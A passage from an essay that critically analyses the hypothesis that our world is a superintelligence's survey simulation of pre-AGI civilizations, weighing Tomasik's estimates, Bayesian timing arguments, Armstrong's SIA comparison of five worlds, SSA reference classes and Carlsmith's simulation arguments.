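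He sets F at 10^-6, assuming that one part in 10^4 of posthumans' computed experience goes to ancestor simulations of some sort and that 1% of those cover the period before space colonization. The rest cover the origin of life, prehistory and the years after the transition. The first figure is an average that depends mostly on unlikely cases. For example, a 0.05% chance that posthumans devote 20% of their computed experience to ancestor simulations would produce it. Tomasik thinks this figure is probably too high, and that the fraction of resources spent on simulating such planets could be anywhere from nearly 100% to less than 10^-15.

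With his numbers, L/S is 10^7, so working on the far future looks ten million times better. He doesn't consider this conclusive, because other inputs could reverse it. Changing F alone could not reverse it, because F cannot exceed 1 and T × D is 10. L/S would therefore stay at about 10 or higher unless T or D were also smaller.

In his estimate, simulations of the period before space colonization make up 1% of ancestor simulations but only a millionth of all computed experience, so their share depends heavily on the comparison. The human share is smaller because F covers every species that reaches this stage and the animals on its planet. If one such civilization in a million is human and simulators choose species in proportion to how common they are, Earth's share is 10^-12. If each simulated Earth also contains 10,000 times as much animal experience as human experience, a ratio Tomasik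 uses in an illustration, the human share is about 10^-16. However, F leaves out small simulations such as Hanson's party, so it doesn't cover everyone who might believe they live before AGI.

F also combines all motives for running these simulations, and Tomasik explains how the mix might change as computing power grows. Simulators might need only a tiny fraction of their resources to run every variation they found interesting, which would push F towards zero. But a few civilizations might value ancestor simulations for their own sake and keep giving them a fixed share of their computing power. Tomasik guesses that this would keep F above about 10^-15 or 10^-20. If so, abundant computing power would be bad for the proposal in two ways. Pre-AGI histories would become a smaller part of everything that superintelligences compute, and a growing share of those histories would come from simulators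 who value them for their own sake rather than from those who want to learn about other AIs.

### Which numbers can be estimated

We can roughly estimate some of the quantities in the formula. The computation needed to simulate a human history is uncertain by a factor of about a thousand on Bostrom's assumptions. We can calculate how many runs a survey needs once we know the question and the required precision. We can also calculate the number of observer-moments in a run from its length and population, if everyone in it is conscious. We have almost no basis for estimating how many superintelligences would want human histories for other reasons, or how much computation they would use on them.

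Those unknown quantities affect the result most. In the first case, the survey would make up half of the total only if everyone else spent less than 100 seconds of one planet-mass computer's time on simulating human history, which is all the survey would use. The enthusiast with a hundred million computers would use about 10^16 times as much computation as the recreational simulators in that case. No plausible improvement in our estimates of brains or sample sizes could make up for uncertainty that large.

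The possibilities range so widely that the share of transition simulations among pre-AGI human histories is likely to be close to either zero or 100%. If there is a 20% chance that no other motive produces such histories, and an 80% chance that recreation produces vastly more of them than surveys do, the expected share is about 20%. That figure comes almost entirely from a guess about what superintelligences value. Turchin and colleagues rank the types of simulation without estimating their shares, which seems wise. They call even the ranking very tentative, and they place science and entertainment together near the top.

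## Whether our place in history supports the proposal

Tallinn and later writers treat our apparent position just before an AI transition as indirect evidence that such transitions are simulated. In their open letter to the simulator, Miller and Turchin write that this improbable timing "strongly suggests" the simulator built our world to study AI.

### The inference in Bayesian form

Let E be the observation that you seem to live shortly before an AI transition. Let T be the hypothesis that you are in a transition simulation, and B the hypothesis that you are in base reality. Bayes' theorem gives

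P(T | E) / P(B | E) = P(T) / P(B) × P(E | T) / P(E | B)

The argument from timing relies on P(E | B) being tiny. If 10^18 people will live in base reality, nearly all of them after the transition, and eight billion live just before it, then P(E | B) is one in 125 million. P(E | T) is close to one, so E seems to favour T overwhelmingly.

But the prior odds depend on the same headcount. Suppose superintelligences run a million transition simulations, each with eight billion people living just before the transition. That makes 8 × 10^15 simulated people, so the prior odds are about 125 to 1 against T, and E raises them to a million to one in favour. If we instead count only the 100 billion real people born before the transition, the prior odds become 80,000 to one in favour of T. E then multiplies them by only 12.5, which again gives a million to one.

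The answer stays the same because it is the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in our position. If we knew what the universe contained, our surprising date would add no information beyond that ratio. The date can help only as evidence of whether our universe has many transition simulations or few.

E is also weak evidence about the simulators' motive. If simulations run as games or for deterrence are as likely to put people in our position as transition simulations are, E doesn't change their relative odds.

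### Armstrong's five worlds

To learn about the universe from our position in it, we need a rule such as SIA or SSA. In a LessWrong reply to Tallinn's talk, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong used SIA to test the tree search idea. SIA favours worlds with many observers whose experience is indistinguishable from yours. Armstrong warned that people often mistake this for favouring large populations as such, but a larger population counts in a world's favour only if it includes more of these observers.

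Armstrong distinguished the question of which stage of history we are in from the question of whether that stage is the last before superintelligence. If we know only that we are somewhere in Tallinn's tree, SIA puts us in the last stage, because most simulated people live there. But we already know what stage we have reached, and SIA may not help us work out whether it is the last.

He compared five worlds. W1 is Tallinn's tree, with eight civilizations at our stage, which is the final one. W2 is the same tree with another stage after ours. W3 has the same structure as W2 but the same total number of civilizations as W1. The other two worlds are linear, with histories that run separately from beginning to end. W4 has as many civilizations at our stage as W1, and W5 has as many in total.

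The table adds illustrative numbers to his sketch. The trees split in two between stages, the linear histories have four stages each, and a civilization counts once for every stage it passes through. The last two columns show each world's probability under SIA, first if all five worlds start out equally likely and then if a world's prior probability is inversely proportional to its total.

| World | At our stage | Total | SIA, equal priors | SIA, priors favouring small totals |
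|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1: tree, we are last | 8 | 15 | 25% | 34% |
| W2: tree, one more stage | 8 | 31 | 25% | 17% |
| W3: like W2, total of W1 | 4 | 15 | 13% | 17% |
| W4: linear, matched at our stage | 8 | 32 | 25% | 16% |
| W5: linear, matched in total | 3.75 on average | 15 | 12% | 16% |

SIA lowers the probability of W3 and W5, which have fewer civilizations like ours, but doesn't favor any of W1, W2 and W4 over the others, because they have equally many. So it gives no reason to think that we are in the last stage rather than the one before, or in a tree rather than in separate histories, which might not be simulated.

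A preference for W1 must therefore come from the prior. Armstrong suggested one that treats the type of world and its total population as independent and makes larger populations less likely. This counts against W2 and W4, while SIA counts against W3 and W5, so W1 is favored. In the special case in the last column, the prior exactly cancels the extra weight SIA gives to larger populations, and the result is the same as SSA with equal priors and a reference class that includes every civilization in the table. The support for Tallinn's tree comes from a choice of prior that others could reasonably reject.

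Even this prior is not enough. A superintelligence might simulate only people close to the transition and use statistical methods for everything earlier. Such a world would have many people like us and a small total population, so we should consider it more probable than W1 unless we thought it very unlikely to begin with. This is a problem for Tallinn's tree but not for Miller and Turchin, whose simulator already fakes most of human history.

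Armstrong's most extreme example is a superintelligence that simulates only you, over and over. With the computation needed to simulate 10^8 histories of eight billion people, it could make roughly 8 × 10^17 copies of you instead of 10^8. SIA would therefore favour this simulator over the surveyor by eight billion to one, and it would dominate unless its prior probability were lower than the surveyor's by an even larger factor. The same reasoning applies to any other hypothesis in which people exactly like you are multiplied.

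SIA strongly favours a universe with a million transition simulations over one with none, since a million times as many people would be in our position. It would favour a universe with a million equally populous games set in our period just as strongly.

### How SSA depends on the reference class

Under SSA, the share of observers in our position matters, not their number. The table shows the chance of finding yourself just before a transition in three possible universes. In the first, humanity dies out soon and only 100 billion people ever live. The second has a long future with 10^18 people and no simulations. The third has the same long future and a million simulations of the eight billion people living just before the transition.

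| Reference class | Short future | Long future, no simulations | Long future, a million simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8% | 1 in 125 million | 0.8% |
| Everyone who seems to live before AGI | 8% | 8% | Nearly 100% |
| Everyone who seems to live just before a transition | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the reference class is everyone, our position in history favours the simulations over a long future without them by about a million to one, but it favours early extinction ten times more strongly. This is the Doomsday argument, which uses the same evidence to support early extinction. If the class contains only people who seem to live before AGI, our position favours the simulations over either alternative by about 12 to one. With the narrowest class, our position provides no evidence.

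The test is demanding if we use the broadest reference class. In *A Stranger Priority*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, Carlsmith (2022) points out that an advanced civilization would plausibly spend most of its resources on its own citizens. If those citizens belong to the reference class and outnumber simulated people, finding that you are not one of them is evidence against living in a universe with such civilizations. In the example, making our position unsurprising would take about a billion simulations rather than a million.

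A commenter on Tallinn's talk had a similar worry. If superintelligences spent only a small fraction of their resources on simulating people from before the transition, we would still have to ask why we live now. Another commenter answered that the origins of superintelligences matter. That is a reason to simulate some people like us, but not to simulate so many that they outnumber everyone else.

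### The empty sky, our early date and our haste

*Our Reality* adds other observations to the evidence from timing. Each is evidence for a simulation only if it would be more common among simulated people than among people at our stage in base reality, which requires the simulator to run that kind of history more often than it really occurs. If the simulator draws a fair sample of real civilizations, the two frequencies are the same and the observation does not change the odds that we are simulated. Even if the simulator does favor such histories, something true of half the civilizations in base reality can at most double those odds.

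Miller and Turchin explain the lack of visible aliens by suggesting that we are worth simulating only if aliens do not constrain us. But the grabby-aliens model implies that real civilizations like ours should also almost always see an empty sky. If 99% of real civilizations at our stage see no aliens, an empty sky raises the odds of being simulated by at most about 1%. The sky would also look empty if intelligent life were extremely rare, or if a simulator making a game left out the aliens to save computation.

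Our early date could be evidence for the proposal if the simulator favours early civilizations, as Miller and Turchin suggest, and if such civilizations are rare in base reality. But the reason they give for this preference assumes that AIs take over space. If AIs do, the deadline in the grabby-aliens model applies, and civilizations at our stage in base reality should also be early. Miller and Turchin's assumption therefore removes most of the need for a simulation to explain our early date.

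Our haste to build AI is supposed to be evidence that we are simulated, because the simulator would run reckless species more often than careful ones, about five times as often in the earlier calculation. If the two kinds are equally common and equally populous, reckless species make up half of real civilizations and five sixths of simulated ones. Being reckless then multiplies the odds of being simulated by about 1.7, which is very weak support.

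Ordinary competition between companies and between states also predicts haste, even without a simulator. This evidence is also in tension with Miller and Turchin's second premise, that humans are not too unusual among species that develop advanced technology. Our haste suggests a simulation only if most such species don't rush, and in that case our AI may be a poor guide to theirs.

All three observations were well known before 2025, and the hypothesis needed an extra assumption about the simulator to explain each one. The opposite observations would have been as easy to explain. One could have said that the simulator included visible aliens to study how neighbours affect an AI transition, or a cautious humanity to find trustworthy trading partners. The explanations may still be true, but they deserve less credit than successful predictions would.

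Evidence from individual lives can also be read either way. Miller and Turchin think it strange that they and their readers are so interested in superintelligence, and count this in favour of their thesis. But people with that interest are the ones who write and read such posts in base reality too. Miller and Turchin also tell the heads of AI companies to have much less confidence in the thesis, because such exciting roles suggest that they are in a game instead. The *Updating* post implies that they should have more confidence, since its simulator is most interested in the people who influence AI.

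One of their predictions does go beyond what we already knew. They expect the simulation to contain glitches, but not ones that would bias which AI we build. Someone working at OpenAI should therefore be less likely to notice or accept a real glitch than someone working at a malaria charity. We could in principle compare the two groups, but people in AI might be more sceptical of strange experiences for reasons unrelated to simulation, and nobody has defined "glitch" precisely enough to count glitches.

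### Evidence that may itself be simulated

All this reasoning uses facts about the universe that a simulator may have invented. Bostrom answered that his argument succeeds whether or not our evidence is simulated. Carlsmith thinks the problem needs more care and distinguishes two types of simulation argument.

A Type 1 argument, such as Bostrom's, starts from empirical claims about the computing power of mature civilizations. Those claims have to be true of the simulators' universe. Suppose you are 99% sure of them and think you have a one in three chance of being simulated if they are true. Even if you are certain to be simulated if they are false, you end up 97% confident that, if you are simulated, your simulators' computers work as our science suggests, which is high confidence about a universe you would know only through a simulation.

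Carlsmith also describes the objection that Bostrom's argument is selectively sceptical. The argument relies on our evidence about what a planet-sized computer could do, but it implies that we should doubt whether the stars are real, since the simulators may well fake them. Our evidence that the stars are real seems at least as good as our evidence about the computer.

A Type 2 argument avoids both objections because it makes no claim about computing. It only rules out a combination of beliefs. Suppose you know you belong to a group, such as people who seem to live early in their civilization's history, and your other evidence does not help show whether you are one of its simulated members. Then you can't reasonably believe both that nearly all the group's members are simulated and that you are not. For example, if you think there is a 20% chance that simulated members outnumber the rest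 by 999,999 to one, you can give a probability of at most one in five million to both that being true and your being unsimulated.

Carlsmith finds this argument forceful and suspects that it extends to simulations of other species. In one of his examples, a human government plans to simulate a billion civilizations of squid-people and no humans. In a second universe with the same structure, another species simulates a billion human civilizations, each of which wrongly expects to simulate squid-people. Carlsmith sees no reason to think your experiences more likely in the first universe than on any one planet in the second. If he is right, being human doesn't rule out being simulated, even if humans plan to simulate only squid-people. Simulators who study alien species would then pose much the same problem as simulators who study their ancestors, though he admits that the squid case is less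 intuitive.

A Type 2 argument doesn't settle how many simulations exist. Someone who started with that 20% could accept a 20% chance of being simulated or lower the 20% to almost zero. Carlsmith thinks the second response looks dogmatic, but it is consistent with the argument.

Carlsmith also resists an argument by Teruji Thomas that we are almost certainly simulated. Suppose you think that, if you are unsimulated, there is a 1% chance that your descendants will create a billion simulated people for every real one. If you keep that estimate, you must conclude that you are at least ten million times more likely to be simulated than not. Carlsmith replies that you can give up the 1% estimate instead. So expecting our own AI to survey other civilizations doesn't force us to conclude that we are almost certainly inside such a survey.

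Switching to a Type 2 argument does not save the proposal about AI transitions, because the proposal depends on empirical claims about the simulators. They must live among other superintelligences, want to know about them, and learn from civilizations like ours. Miller and Turchin treat the absence of aliens and how early we live as clues, but they also think most cosmic details are probably fake.

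Defenders of the proposal could reply that a survey is useful only if it is accurate, so the simulator would copy the real facts wherever they affect what AI a civilization builds. That seems right, and it makes the proposal more coherent than the theory that we live in someone's fantasy. But it gives us a reason to trust our evidence only if we already accept that the simulator is running a survey.

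### Weighing worlds instead of copies

A commenter on *Our Reality* argued that we should assign probabilities to possible worlds, not to the places a mind might occupy within one, and so rejected the question of where we probably are. All the copies of you in a world make the same choice and jointly shape that world, so the commenter thought it a mistake to count the world once per copy. Many of the copies may also be irrelevant to what you should do, like a stranger who is thinking about you but whom you will never meet.

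In an example with invented numbers, a world contains you and 999 simulated copies of you, and all of you must decide whether to spend a year making AI safer. The work lowers each one's happiness by one unit, and the unsimulated one's work adds 1,000 units in base reality. If you count copies, you have one chance in 1,000 of being the unsimulated one, so your expected gain is one unit, which equals your loss. If you count the world once and add up everyone's happiness, the gain of 1,000 units equals the total loss. The work is clearly worthwhile only if you ignore the copies' happiness.

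The disagreement is therefore more about which lives to care about than about probability. Armstrong holds the related view that probabilities in these problems have no meaning and only decisions matter. He also thinks that people who use different rules can reach the same decision if they differ in how much responsibility they take for their copies.

One participant replied to the commenter that being in a simulation could matter in practice, because its owners might switch it off once we discovered them. The reality that matters to someone in a simulation would then be the simulation together with its owners. Another participant doubted that this discovery would spoil the simulation, because people in real civilizations may also come to believe, reasonably but wrongly, that they are simulated. This belief could affect the AI they build, so an accurate survey should include it.

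The first participant also pointed out that a simulator of aliens may be running civilizations that never existed. In that case there is no unsimulated version of you whose choice could match yours, so the commenter's advice to care about base reality is harder to apply. It might still apply because, according to a further comment, nobody would bother to simulate you unless your decisions were correlated with decisions that control real resources, so for most goals you should act as though yours do.
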